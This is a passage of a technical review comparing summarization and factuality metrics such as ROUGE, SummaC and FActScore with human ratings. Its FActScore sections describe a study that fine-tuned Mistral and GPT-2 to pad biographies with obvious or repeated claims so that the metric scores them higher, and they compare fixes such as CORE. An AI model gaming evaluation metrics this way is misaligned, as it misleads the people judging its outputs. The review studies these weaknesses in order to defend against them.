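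They also checked whether such ranges were wide enough by splitting the systems and articles in half, calculating a range from one half, and seeing whether it contained the correlation in the other half. For the question-answering metric QAEval, it did in 98% of trials on SummEval and 94% on REALSumm. When they resampled only the articles and kept the systems fixed, the figures fell to 70% and 68%. The choice of systems therefore adds a lot of uncertainty, which rating more articles would not remove.

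The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that another metric is better than ROUGE. Of the nine alternatives that Deutsch and colleagues tested, only QAEval and BERTScore were significantly better in several settings. QAEval generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how similar words are in context, so it can match "cramped" with "small".

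### Paraphrase

The example about the noisy rooms shows the most obvious cause of disagreement, which is that ROUGE gives no credit for saying the same thing in different words. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. If it were the main problem, BERTScore should agree with people much better than ROUGE does. In SummEval's results for relevance, BERTScore is only slightly better, with a system-level tau of 0.43 against 0.41 for ROUGE-1. But on the same ratings, Deutsch and colleagues report 0.77 for BERTScore and 0.45 for ROUGE. Differences in set-up, perhaps including the number of references, presumably explain the discrepancy.

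SummEval may also understate the problem. Every system that Fabbri and colleagues scored took at least 94% of the words in its summaries from the article. Systems that copy this much rarely paraphrase, so they rarely lose points for paraphrasing well. ROUGE should agree less with human ratings when some systems copy and others use their own words, because it will tend to favour whichever group's vocabulary is closer to the reference.

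### Few references, and poor ones

More references give a summary more chances to match. In the 2003 DUC task of summarizing several articles together, using four references instead of one raised ROUGE-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.69 to 0.79, but ROUGE-1's stayed at 0.58. In SummEval, which used 11 references, ROUGE still did not agree strongly with human ratings.

The quality of the references matters as well as their number. SummEval's experts also rated the original CNN/DailyMail references, which averaged only 3.77 out of 5 for relevance. Ten of the machine outputs, including LEAD-3, scored higher. The references averaged 3.26 for coherence, because many of them are separate bullet points run together.

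Some reference summaries contain material unrelated to the article. One, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. A summary that rightly left this line out would have lower ROUGE recall than if it had included the line. When a system already writes better summaries than the references, improving it further may even lower its ROUGE score.

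### Shared topics counted as shared information

Two summaries can share many words without reporting the same facts. *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries* (Deutsch and Roth, 2021) gives the example of a reference summary that reads "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". The correct summary "Nadal lost to Federer" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.5, while "Nadal beat Federer yesterday", which reverses the result, scores a perfect 1.0. ROUGE-2 gives both summaries a score of 0 because neither shares a pair of adjacent words with the reference.

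Deutsch and Roth examined the word matches behind ROUGE-1 scores, using news summaries from 2008 in which human annotators had marked every phrase with the fact it expressed. On average, at most 25% of the matches were between phrases expressing the same fact. The rest came from words that happened to appear in both summaries.

They then sorted the matches by grammar. About 71% involved words that indicate the topic, such as nouns and names, and 55% involved stopwords. These categories overlap because "the" can be part of a noun phrase. Only 2.2% belonged to a matching combination of a verb with its subject or object, which would show that the summaries agreed about who did what. That figure underestimates the shared information, because a phrase such as "the Turkish journalist" also conveys a fact, so the 25% is a fairer estimate.

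BERTScore did worse on the same test, at 15%, so recognizing similar words doesn't solve this problem. QAEval reached 42%, probably because a summary earns points only if it contains the correct answer to a question about the reference.

ROUGE can correlate with human ratings even if most of its matches don't reflect shared facts. When Deutsch and Roth recalculated ROUGE using only noun phrases, its system-level Pearson correlation with human ratings hardly changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, and its summary-level correlation fell only from 0.49 to 0.45. On that collection, systems that mentioned the right people, places and things evidently also tended to report the right facts about them. This would not hold for a system that always found the right topic but often got the facts wrong.

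### Systems of similar quality

SummEval, like most such collections, includes both strong and weak systems. T5, BART and Pegasus had the highest ROUGE-1 scores, and the experts also rated them highest for relevance, so ROUGE could separate them from the weaker systems. But among these three, T5 had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the lowest relevance rating, 4.23 compared with 4.25 for BART and up to 4.27 for Pegasus. The differences in ratings are too small to determine which system was best.

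Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent conference papers and found that new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of only 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. They therefore recalculated the system-level correlation using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by 0.5 points or less. Tau fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0 on REALSumm. These lower values are about what random guessing would give, so most of ROUGE's apparent accuracy had come from pairs with larger score differences.

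Deutsch and colleagues warn that they had few close pairs to work with. On SummEval, only about 24 of the 120 possible pairs were close. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered about 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. If it had ordered three more correctly, tau would have been 0.33. So the result means that nobody had good evidence for treating a gain of half a point in ROUGE as an improvement, but it doesn't prove that small gains are meaningless.

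Bhandari and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the systems that people had rated highest. When they included both extractive and abstractive systems, every metric's correlation with human ratings fell, and some became negative. Among abstractive systems alone, however, ROUGE-2 still agreed well with the ratings. On a news collection from 2009, ROUGE-2's correlation turned negative once the comparison covered fewer than the best 50 of about 55 systems. The positive correlation across all the systems apparently came from a few very poor ones. They did not test these results for significance because they had too few systems.

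ROUGE may still be useful for tracking progress over several years. Deutsch and colleagues argue that if scores keep rising, quality probably rises too, even though some individual improvements are not real. This long-term trend does little to help a researcher choose between two versions of the same system.

### Noise in the human ratings

Flaws in ROUGE explain only part of its disagreement with human ratings. If people would rank the systems differently when shown different articles, even a perfect metric could not match their ranking every time.

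Deutsch and colleagues estimated how stable the human rankings of systems are by repeatedly drawing two random sets of up to 100 rated articles and comparing the rankings from each. The two rankings agreed with a tau of at most 0.8 to 0.85. ROUGE's rankings were also unstable on 100 articles, but became almost constant on the full test set of 11,490. The stability of the human rankings had nearly leveled off by 100 articles, especially on SummEval, so they recommend making the ratings more consistent instead of just collecting more.

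ROUGE's agreement with human ratings also depends on what is being rated. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 had their lowest correlations on relevance and coherence, the two dimensions on which SummEval's experts disagreed most. Disagreement among the raters may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.41 for relevance and 0.53 for consistency.

Crowdworkers had trouble rating the dimensions separately. One summary in SummEval was factually correct but repetitive, with the phrase "camera camera camera" in the middle. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowdworkers noticed a problem but marked the summary down for its facts as well as its writing. A metric that correctly penalized only the writing would have disagreed with their ratings.

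Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain all of ROUGE's low agreement with them on close pairs, because BERTScore did better against equally noisy ratings. On the fifth of SummEval pairs with the closest BERTScore values, BERTScore had a tau of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for ROUGE on the fifth with the closest ROUGE scores. These were not the same pairs, and there were only about 24 in each set.

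### From GPT-3 to current models

The systems in SummEval and REALSumm date from 2017 to 2020, and most were trained on CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries. Large language models can write a summary from an instruction, without that training. Dai and colleagues describe an early comparison by Goyal and colleagues (2022), who tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. GPT-3's summaries scored much lower on automatic metrics than those of the best specially trained systems, but people who saw the summaries side by side preferred GPT-3's.

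Random error would not produce such a reversal. It probably arose because the trained systems had learned to imitate the wording, length and choice of detail in the references, and GPT-3 had not. If so, a metric that rewards similarity to a reference was systematically biased against the model people preferred. This is also a reason to avoid ROUGE as a training target.

Neither 0.45 nor 0.73 should therefore be quoted as ROUGE's agreement with people on summaries from current models. Those models paraphrase more, and they are similar in quality because all are fairly good at summarizing news. Both differences should make ROUGE less reliable than it was in 2020. Comparing two current models requires human ratings of their own summaries, preferably from raters who judge the two side by side, as Deutsch and colleagues recommended for systems close in quality.

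## ROUGE and entailment metrics on the same summaries

ROUGE ordered about 87% of system pairs correctly on REALSumm, and SummaC averaged 74% balanced accuracy on its own benchmark. These figures don't show which metric is better, because the summaries, the raters and the questions the raters answered were all different. Several studies have compared ROUGE with an entailment metric on the same summaries, mostly summaries of reviews. The entailment metric usually agreed with people better than ROUGE did, though seldom closely.

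### Hotel summaries and three raters

Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett (2022), in *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, summarized the hotel reviews in SPACE one aspect at a time, such as rooms or food. A hotel's 100 reviews were too long for GPT-3.5, so they built pipelines that first shortened the input, either by extracting relevant sentences or summarizing it in chunks. They compared three of these pipelines with AceSum, an older abstractive system, and QFSumm, which copies sentences from the reviews.

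The three researchers rated the summaries of 50 randomly chosen hotel-aspect pairs. Factuality (1 to 3) measured whether at least one review supported each claim. Faithfulness (1 to 5) measured whether the summary chose the most widely held views, and relevance (1 to 5) measured whether it kept to the aspect.

For the entailment scores, GPT-3.5 split each summary into simple statements, and SummaC-ZS scored each statement against the review sentences. Factuality was measured as the average of each statement's highest score, and faithfulness as the share of statements that at least three review sentences supported.

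These are the Spearman correlations with the human ratings. (Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's, calculated on ranks.)

| Human rating | Entailment | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Faithfulness | 0.29 | −0.03 |

With roughly 250 summaries, chance alone could easily produce a coefficient within 0.12 of zero. ROUGE therefore had no detectable relation to either rating. The averages for each system show why:

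| System | ROUGE-1 | Highest entailment score, average × 100 | Factuality, out of 3 | Faithfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceSum | 32.4 | 92.5 | 3.00 | 4.91 |
| GPT-3.5 after topic sorting and extraction | 25.2 | 84.7 | 2.86 | 4.83 |
| GPT-3.5 after extraction | 25.1 | 87.5 | 2.88 | 4.79 |
| GPT-3.5 after topic sorting and chunking | 23.5 | 82.1 | 2.85 | 4.86 |
| QFSumm | 19.2 | 91.6 | 3.00 | 4.88 |

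AceSum and QFSumm both had perfect factuality ratings, but one had the highest ROUGE score and the other the lowest. Both scored above the GPT-3.5 pipelines on entailment and in the raters' factuality scores. Much of the 0.36 may come from this difference between groups of systems. If so, it is weaker evidence that entailment can rank two summaries from the same system.

### Ratings close to the maximum

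No metric could have come near a correlation of 1 on these ratings, because most of the summaries had the same factuality score, and ranking tied summaries does not raise a metric's correlation. Factuality averaged 2.92 out of 3 across the five systems. The smallest possible deduction was a third of a point, when one of the three raters took off a point, so at least three-quarters of the summaries must have had a perfect score.

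If a share p of the summaries are flawed, all equally, then a metric that puts every flawed summary below every flawless one has a Spearman correlation of about

√(3p(1 − p))

If each flawed summary lost a full point, about 8% were flawed and the ceiling is 0.48. If each lost only a third of a point, about 25% were flawed and the ceiling is 0.75. The 0.36 looks better when compared with either ceiling. The ceiling applies to ROUGE too, so it doesn't explain the gap between the metrics.

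Metrics also have smaller differences to detect when all the summaries are good. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) found in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* that automatic metrics disagree with one another within any narrow range of scores, high or low. They suggest that summaries in a narrow range are hard to rank because they are similar.

### Was the comparison fair to ROUGE?

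Bhaskar and colleagues criticize ROUGE for penalizing "The reviewers found the rooms to be clean" when the reference has "The rooms were clean". The sentences share only three words, so the ROUGE-1 F1 is only 0.5. But their NLI model had a similar weakness. Given a guest's complaint that the room "felt like an oven", the model scored support for "The room was warm" at 0.97, but for "The reviews said that the room was warm" at only 0.01.

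GPT-3.5 removed attribution phrases when it split the summaries into statements, but only the entailment metrics used the rewritten text. ROUGE might have done better on that text too, although removing these short phrases would not have fixed its low score for QFSumm, which copies whole sentences from guests.

The correlations also come from only one of the two datasets, SPACE. Bhaskar and colleagues rated summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews too, but reported no correlations for them because the raters agreed less. Their agreement coefficient for factuality was 0.26, compared with 0.64 on SPACE (1 is perfect agreement).

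On that second dataset, the averages support entailment over ROUGE for faithfulness but not for factuality. A small abstractive system called FewSum had the highest ROUGE-1 scores on both Amazon and Yelp, but it came last in the raters' faithfulness scores and in the count of supporting sentences. Raters gave it 2.74 for factuality, slightly above all three GPT-3.5 pipelines, although its entailment score on Amazon was 24 and theirs were 66 to 68. Bhaskar and colleagues blame invented statements for FewSum's poor results, which would fit the entailment score but not their own factuality ratings. Either the entailment metric failed to detect a lot of real support or the raters missed many invented statements.

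### One sentence and one review at a time

Malon tested the individual decisions an entailment metric depends on. He took one human-written summary for each of 60 Amazon products and paired every sentence in it with each of the product's eight reviews, which made 1,920 pairs. Three crowdworkers decided whether the review mostly supported the sentence, and the majority vote became the label. They found support in 627 pairs, about a third. Malon called the dataset ReviewNLI.

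He then chose the best cut-off for each metric on 28 of the products and tested it on the other 32. AUC, in the last column, is the chance that a metric scores a random supported pair above a random unsupported one. Guessing would give 0.5 in both columns.

| Metric | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, whole review at once | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| SummaC, one review sentence at a time | 0.73 | 0.78 |
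| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Malon used ROUGE with the review in place of a reference summary and calculated precision, the share of the summary sentence's words that also occur in the review. Recall would make little sense here, because one sentence should not repeat most of a review. The result therefore evaluates word overlap as a substitute for entailment and has no bearing on how well ROUGE works with a good reference.

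Word overlap can be high when a review contradicts a summary sentence and low when the review supports it. For example, the invented review "The room was not clean, and the bright light kept us awake" contains every word of "The room was clean and bright", so the precision is 1 even though the review contradicts the sentence. In an example from Malon's instructions to the crowdworkers, a mother writes that her daughter's tights are well made and "have already lasted several washings". This supports a summary sentence calling them durable and washable, but only 6 of the sentence's 16 words appear in the review, and five of those are words like "are" and "and".

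SummaC's lead over ROUGE shrinks by about half when its NLI model processes the review one sentence at a time. Reviewers often spread their evidence over several sentences, and no single sentence may be enough to support the summary. Some of SummaC's lead therefore comes from how much text the NLI model processes at once.

ReviewNLI is good evidence of how well a metric judges whether a summary sentence is supported, but it doesn't test whether the metric favors useful sentences. People wrote all the sentences as part of real summaries, so few were likely to be trivial. If the collection had included "It is a shoe", the correct label would have been "supported", and accepting it would have raised a metric's accuracy.

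### Negative correlations on Amazon reviews

Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, went back to the 32 products in Malon's test set. Three raters with experience in opinion summarization scored 13 summaries of each product: one by a person, three by older systems and nine by large language models. These are some of the summary-level Spearman correlations:

| Human rating | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | SummaC |
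|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | −0.35 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Aspect coverage | −0.44 | −0.51 | 0.24 |
| Specificity | −0.30 | −0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fluency | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.23 |

ROUGE did worse than guessing, and it did worst on aspect coverage, where comparison with a reference should help most. This is probably because people wrote the references in the first person, as if they were reviews. The older systems had been trained on reviews and tended to write the same way, while the language models had no such training. Raters gave the older systems between 1.4 and 2.7 for faithfulness and the language models between 4.4 and 5.0, so a metric that rewarded the style of a review would have favoured the less faithful summaries.

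SummaC correlated about as well with fluency as with faithfulness, although it doesn't measure fluency. The most likely reason is that the older systems were worse at everything and SummaC gave them lower scores. So its correlation of 0.26 with specificity doesn't show that it rewards specific statements.

Entailment metrics do not always match human ratings better than ROUGE does. In *OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan, 2023), two annotators rated 14 systems' summaries of Yelp reviews. Applied to whole documents, SummaC had a system-level Kendall's tau of 0.40 with ratings of sentiment consistency, against −0.29 for ROUGE-1. On individual summaries, though, ROUGE-L correlated slightly better with ratings of whether a summary covered the main aspects, at 0.14 to SummaC's 0.06. Both correlations are too weak to be much use in choosing between two summaries. The annotators ranked GPT-3.5 first on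 all four dimensions, but its ROUGE-1 score was twelfth.

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for ROUGE over SummaC on summaries of particular perspectives. ROUGE correlated moderately with human labels, while SummaC did poorly. AlignScore, which also checks a summary against its source, was reliable for faithfulness, so the problem seems to be SummaC itself rather than checking summaries against their source.

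ROUGE might also have done better with more references, and the Yelp collection has only one per business. *References Matter* found that each increase in the number of references on SummEval improved the correlations for individual summaries. But adding more first-person references to the Amazon data would probably not have fixed the negative correlations.

### HIRO's readers against ROUGE-L

Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers 50 reviews of a hotel or product, then had them compare two summaries of it. The summaries came from six sources: HIRO-doc, Mistral 7B, Hercules, the extractive system SemAE, a random review and the references. Crowdworkers judged each of the 15 possible pairs three times for each of 20 hotels and products, which gave 900 ratings.

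The crowdworkers preferred HIRO-doc to every other source overall, and also for accuracy and detail. For coherence, its lead over Mistral was not statistically significant. ROUGE-L gives a very different ranking on SPACE:

| System | ROUGE-L, SPACE | Prevalence, SPACE | ROUGE-L, AmaSum | Prevalence, AmaSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO-doc | 20.5 | 44.0 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.6 | 41.3 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
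| Hercules | 27.2 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| SemAE | 23.5 | 29.2 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Random review | 17.1 | 18.0 | 9.5 | 16.3 |

On SPACE, ROUGE-L scores Hercules almost seven points above HIRO-doc. Crowdworkers ranked HIRO-doc first, but their results pool hotels from SPACE with products from AmaSum, so they don't prove that people and ROUGE disagree. On AmaSum, ROUGE-L also ranks HIRO-doc first. Without separate human results for the hotels, nobody can say how badly ROUGE-L did on them.

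Prevalence, the entailment-based metric, counts supporting reviews. It ranks HIRO-doc, the crowdworkers' favourite, first on SPACE but third on AmaSum, below a random review. ROUGE ranks HIRO-doc first on AmaSum but not on SPACE.

### When the references are generic

The SPACE references may explain why ROUGE-L favoured Hercules there. On average, references for other hotels support 50.2% of a SPACE reference, by Hosking and colleagues' measure of genericness. One reference begins by calling the staff "very friendly, courteous and helpful" and then says that the hotel and room were clean. A summary with no details specific to the hotel can match much of that.

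On SPACE, the four most generic abstractive systems also have the four highest ROUGE-L scores. Their genericness ranges from 36 to 71 and their scores from 22.9 to 27.2. The other three have genericness between 20 and 34 and scores between 18.2 and 20.5. The pattern does not hold on AmaSum, where the references have a genericness of only 7.0 and HIRO-doc has the highest ROUGE-L score with a genericness of 9.4.

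This evidence is only suggestive, because the three less generic systems on SPACE are also the three that use a large language model. Their style differs from the references in other ways, and the prompt for HIRO-doc limited it to 60 words, while the references average 82.

AceSum is a second case. Bhaskar and colleagues measured genericity by checking each statement in a summary against the same system's summaries for other pairs of a hotel and an aspect. They averaged each statement's highest entailment score, so a statement that could appear anywhere scores close to 1. HIRO's genericness, introduced two years later, is nearly the same idea, but HIRO subtracts it from a score for support. Bhaskar and colleagues reported genericity separately, which avoids having to choose a weight.

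| System | ROUGE-1 | Statements with five or more supports | Genericity | Relevance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceSum | 32.4 | 71.0% | 0.828 | 3.62 |
| GPT-3.5 after topic sorting and extraction | 25.2 | 44.4% | 0.738 | 4.32 |
| GPT-3.5 after extraction | 25.1 | 52.2% | 0.759 | 3.93 |
| GPT-3.5 after topic sorting and chunking | 23.5 | 41.0% | 0.781 | 4.60 |
| QFSumm | 19.2 | 41.8% | 0.640 | 2.30 |

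AceSum has the best ROUGE score, the most widely supported statements and the most generic summaries, but the raters found its summaries less relevant than those from any of the GPT-3.5 pipelines. Its summary of the rooms at one Toronto hotel describes them only as spacious and comfortable, with a bathroom that is "a bit big" and contains a king-size bed and a sofa. A GPT-3.5 summary of the same rooms mentions a noisy air conditioner and a slow shower drain.

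Relevance here meant keeping to the aspect, so the low rating is not a direct penalty for being generic. Nobody rated whether the summaries were specific or useful. Still, the ratings show that support has little to do with other kinds of quality. Ranking the five systems by average highest entailment score almost reverses their order for relevance, and only AceSum and QFSumm stay in the same order relative to each other.

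### Choosing a metric, and gaming it

An NLI model is better than ROUGE at judging whether a source supports a particular claim. ReviewNLI tests this directly, and SummaC has a large lead there. ROUGE is better suited to judging whether a summary includes what a person would have included, since it can at least penalize omissions. But its references must be worth imitating in both content and style, and the first-person Amazon references were not. Neither metric can show that a summary would help someone choose a hotel.

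Better correlation with human ratings does not make a metric harder to game, because a developer who wants a higher score can produce summaries unlike any in the rated sample. SummaC correlated positively with specificity on the Amazon summaries, yet the generic sentence "The hotel was a building" scored 99.9% on SPACE. Bhaskar and colleagues warned that a system could game their own metric with "safe" statements, so they measured genericity.

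ROUGE, for all its poor correlations, would reject that sentence. It has five words and the SPACE references average 82, so even if all five matched, its ROUGE-1 F1 would be only

2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 82) = 0.11

ROUGE-L can't be higher than ROUGE-1, and a random review has a ROUGE-L of 0.17. But ROUGE mostly protects against short summaries. CopyCat wrote the most generic summaries of any system in the comparison, and it still had a higher ROUGE-L on SPACE than HIRO-doc. AceSum came first on both kinds of metric, so requiring a good score on both would not have exposed it either.

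## Obvious and repeated facts in FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluates biographies that language models write from memory. Unlike a summary, such a biography has no source text to check it against, so the paper uses Wikipedia. Its metric reports factual precision, the share of a text's individual claims that a knowledge source supports. Obvious sentences inflate this score in much the same way as they inflate a SummaC score.

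### From a biography to a percentage

FActScore has a language model split the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each give one piece of information. For each fact, it retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a model judge whether the fact is true. A text's factual precision is the share of its facts judged true, and a system's score is the average precision across the prompts it answered.

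Min and colleagues had good reason to split sentences, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which a single verdict on each sentence would have hidden. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. For each system, the best automatic version of the metric came within two points of the human score.

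FActScore counts every claim equally, so obvious claims can inflate the score. If a biography makes ten claims and five are true, it scores 50%. Adding ten obvious claims, such as "She was a person" and "She had a name", raises the score to 15 ÷ 20 = 75%, although all five errors remain.

FActScore's human annotators could label a claim irrelevant, and the published percentages imply that irrelevant claims counted against the system. But they would probably have accepted "She was a person" because it is about the right subject. The automatic version checks only whether a claim is true.

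### Models tuned to state the obvious

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to exploit this weakness. For each of five people, they wrote one text full of obvious facts and another that repeated a single easy fact. The obvious texts include "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight" and "Song Kang won't live forever". One of the repetitive texts contains 20 versions of the claim that Adil Rami plays football.

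They gave these samples to the language model Mistral 7B, which wrote more texts in both styles. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, on these texts. The last column of the table shows the scores after their proposed fix, also called CORE.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
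| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on FActScore by stating obvious facts than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. A statement such as "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight" requires no information about her. Repetition worked much less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

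The gains were smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. On medical questions, Jiang and colleagues used SAFE, a similar metric that checks claims against web search results. Mistral's ordinary answers scored 83.4%, its obvious ones 83.6% and its repetitive ones 87.3%.

Padding could also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary responses, falsified about half of the supported claims and appended sentences from the tuned models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted texts outscored the clean ones, and in one test this took fewer than ten. With CORE, the corrupted texts never outscored the clean ones.

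### Choosing which claims to check

CORE works between the splitting and the checking. It selects a subset of the claims, and only those go on to be checked.

Jiang and colleagues' method first gives each claim a weight for how surprising it is. For biographies, they listed nine statements that are true of almost anyone they might ask about, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X exists". A model estimates the claim's probability given each statement, and the weight is −log p, where p is the highest of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. If one of the nine statements entails the claim, the weight ends up slightly below zero.

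Next, an NLI model compares every pair of claims. If either entails the other, CORE may keep only one of them. It then finds the permitted set with the highest total weight, which excludes any claim with a negative weight. (It can also require a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because the splitting step sometimes distorts the text.)

Here is an invented example:

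| Claim about a footballer | Probability | Weight | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was a person. | 0.99 | below 0 | No |
| He played football. | 0.05 | 3.0 | No |
| He was a professional footballer. | 0.04 | 3.2 | No |
| He was a professional defender for AC Milan. | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes |
| He was born in Lyon. | 0.002 | 6.2 | Yes |

The claim about AC Milan entails the two vaguer claims about football, so CORE keeps only the one with the highest weight of the three. If he played for another club but the other claims are true, FActScore gives the text 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, while CORE gives it 1 ÷ 2 = 50%.

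CORE reduces the advantage that weaker statements have under entailment. A specific claim is never more probable than a claim it entails, so CORE usually keeps the specific one, and the text loses credit if that claim is false. This works only if the text makes the specific claim. A text that says only that the man played football can't lose credit for getting the details wrong.

CORE uses the weights only to select claims, and every selected claim counts equally in the final score. "He trained hard" fits nearly every footballer, but CORE would probably still select it because none of the nine statements entails it. Claims like this may be one reason Mistral's obvious biographies still scored 36.2%.

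The experiment was also a fairly easy test for CORE, because the sample texts mention breathing, existing, having abilities and being known to somebody, and all four ideas are on the list of nine statements. A system that padded its biographies with other kinds of obvious statements might do better.

CORE's filtering also lowers the scores of ordinary texts. Mistral's scores fell by 4.4 points for ordinary biographies, but by 12.1 for ordinary medical answers. Either the medical answers contained many obvious or repeated claims, or CORE discarded useful ones.

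### Adding recall by counting claims

Even with a perfect filter, a text could score 100% by making one true, informative claim. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their metric does not measure recall. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it.

The FActScore software includes a length penalty for this problem. By default, it lowers the score of a text with fewer than ten claims, according to a copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. A text with ten obvious claims therefore avoids the penalty.

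SAFE introduced a more demanding measure, F1@K, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted for their own metric. Like any F1 score, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it calculates recall from a count. If the evidence supports S of a text's claims, then

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. If S is 0, so is the score.

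With K = 20, the biography with five true claims out of ten has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, so its F1@20 is 0.33. A text whose only claim is true has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1@20 is 0.10.

F1@K penalizes very short answers in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on biographies. The version that wrote roughly one sentence per person had the highest precision of the six, 0.374, but its recall was 0.019 and its F1@K was the lowest.

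F1@K, however, rewards padding more than precision alone does. Adding ten obvious claims to the example raises both precision and recall to 0.75, so F1@20 also rises to 0.75. F1@20 gains 0.42, compared with 0.25 for precision, because each obvious claim improves both precision and recall. A text of 20 obvious claims gets a perfect 1. Repeated claims have the same effect unless the splitting step removes them.

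Another problem is that a system's score depends on its competitors, because Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses they were comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could shift the F1@K of identical responses by more than 0.1. If enough competitors padded their answers, K would rise and a concise, accurate answer would lose recall.

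The metric produces some obvious claims when it extracts claims from a text. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the claims that SAFE and VERISCORE extracted from the same texts, and the annotators preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and four overlapping claims about Longwood House from another. The first of the four was that the house is a place, and the last was that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If the house were an ordinary Napoleonic museum, two of the four claims would still be true, so the exaggeration would score 50%.

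VERISCORE extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, which removes opinions and advice. It can still extract obvious claims, such as that somebody is a person, because evidence can easily confirm them. Amatya and colleagues found that VERISCORE also gives credit for repeated and irrelevant claims.

Some papers still count facts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VERISCORE as its main metric and treats the recall part as a measure of helpfulness. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures informativeness as the total number of atomic facts, correct or not, so even a false claim raises a text's informativeness score.

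### Filtering, counting and subtracting

A third approach, SAP, subtracts half of a hotel summary's genericness from its support. The table applies all three approaches to invented texts. The scores are based on the assumptions that CORE removes all the obvious claims and no others, and that a text with no claims left scores 0. Genericness is calculated as if texts about other people, once names are removed, support all the obvious claims and none of the others.

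| Text | Precision | F1@20 | Precision with CORE | F1@20 with CORE | Precision − ½ genericness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 informative claims, 5 true | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 10 obvious claims | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 obvious claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 informative claim, true | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Only F1@20 with CORE ranks these texts sensibly, because CORE stops the padding from earning credit and F1@20 penalizes the text with a single claim. Jiang and colleagues applied CORE to SAFE's claims but reported only precision, so their results don't show how well the combination works on real texts.

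Subtracting half of genericness still leaves each obvious claim worth half a point. Padding therefore raises any score below 0.5, and 20 obvious claims score the same as a real biography with five errors. Malon's masks for opinion prevalence give obvious sentences no credit but still count them in the total, which would reduce the padded biography's score to 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. CORE also gives such claims no credit but removes them from the total, so padding doesn't change the score.

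The advantage of genericness is that nobody has to list common statements in advance. If most footballers' biographies say that their subject trained hard, the comparison will show that. But the subjects have to be similar, because "He trained hard" could look distinctive among biographies of painters and politicians.

### Recall against a list of facts

*LongRecall* (2025) instead defines recall as the share of reference facts that a text's claims cover, singly or in combination. Jafari and colleagues build a list of reference facts from retrieved documents. Their instructions to the language model that extracts the facts include "Avoid general statements that apply to many things," so obvious claims should earn no recall.

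Obvious claims can still raise precision, but the benefit is much smaller. Suppose the list has ten facts and the biography with five true claims covers three of them. Its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.38. Adding ten obvious claims raises precision from 0.5 to 0.75 but leaves recall unchanged, so F1 rises by only about 0.05, to 0.43. The same addition raises F1@20 by 0.42.

The results of Jafari and colleagues also show that more claims do not necessarily mean better coverage. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims for every fact on the list and covered 44.4% of the facts. GPT-4o mini wrote 5.2 claims per fact and covered 42.6%, and its precision was ten points higher.

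Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are generally much better at precision than at recall. This was true of all six models they tested on biographies and on a set of general writing prompts, but of only three on LongFact. The comparison also depends on the list of facts used to measure recall, since adding minor facts to it would lower recall even if the answers stayed the same.

### When the missing fact is the answer

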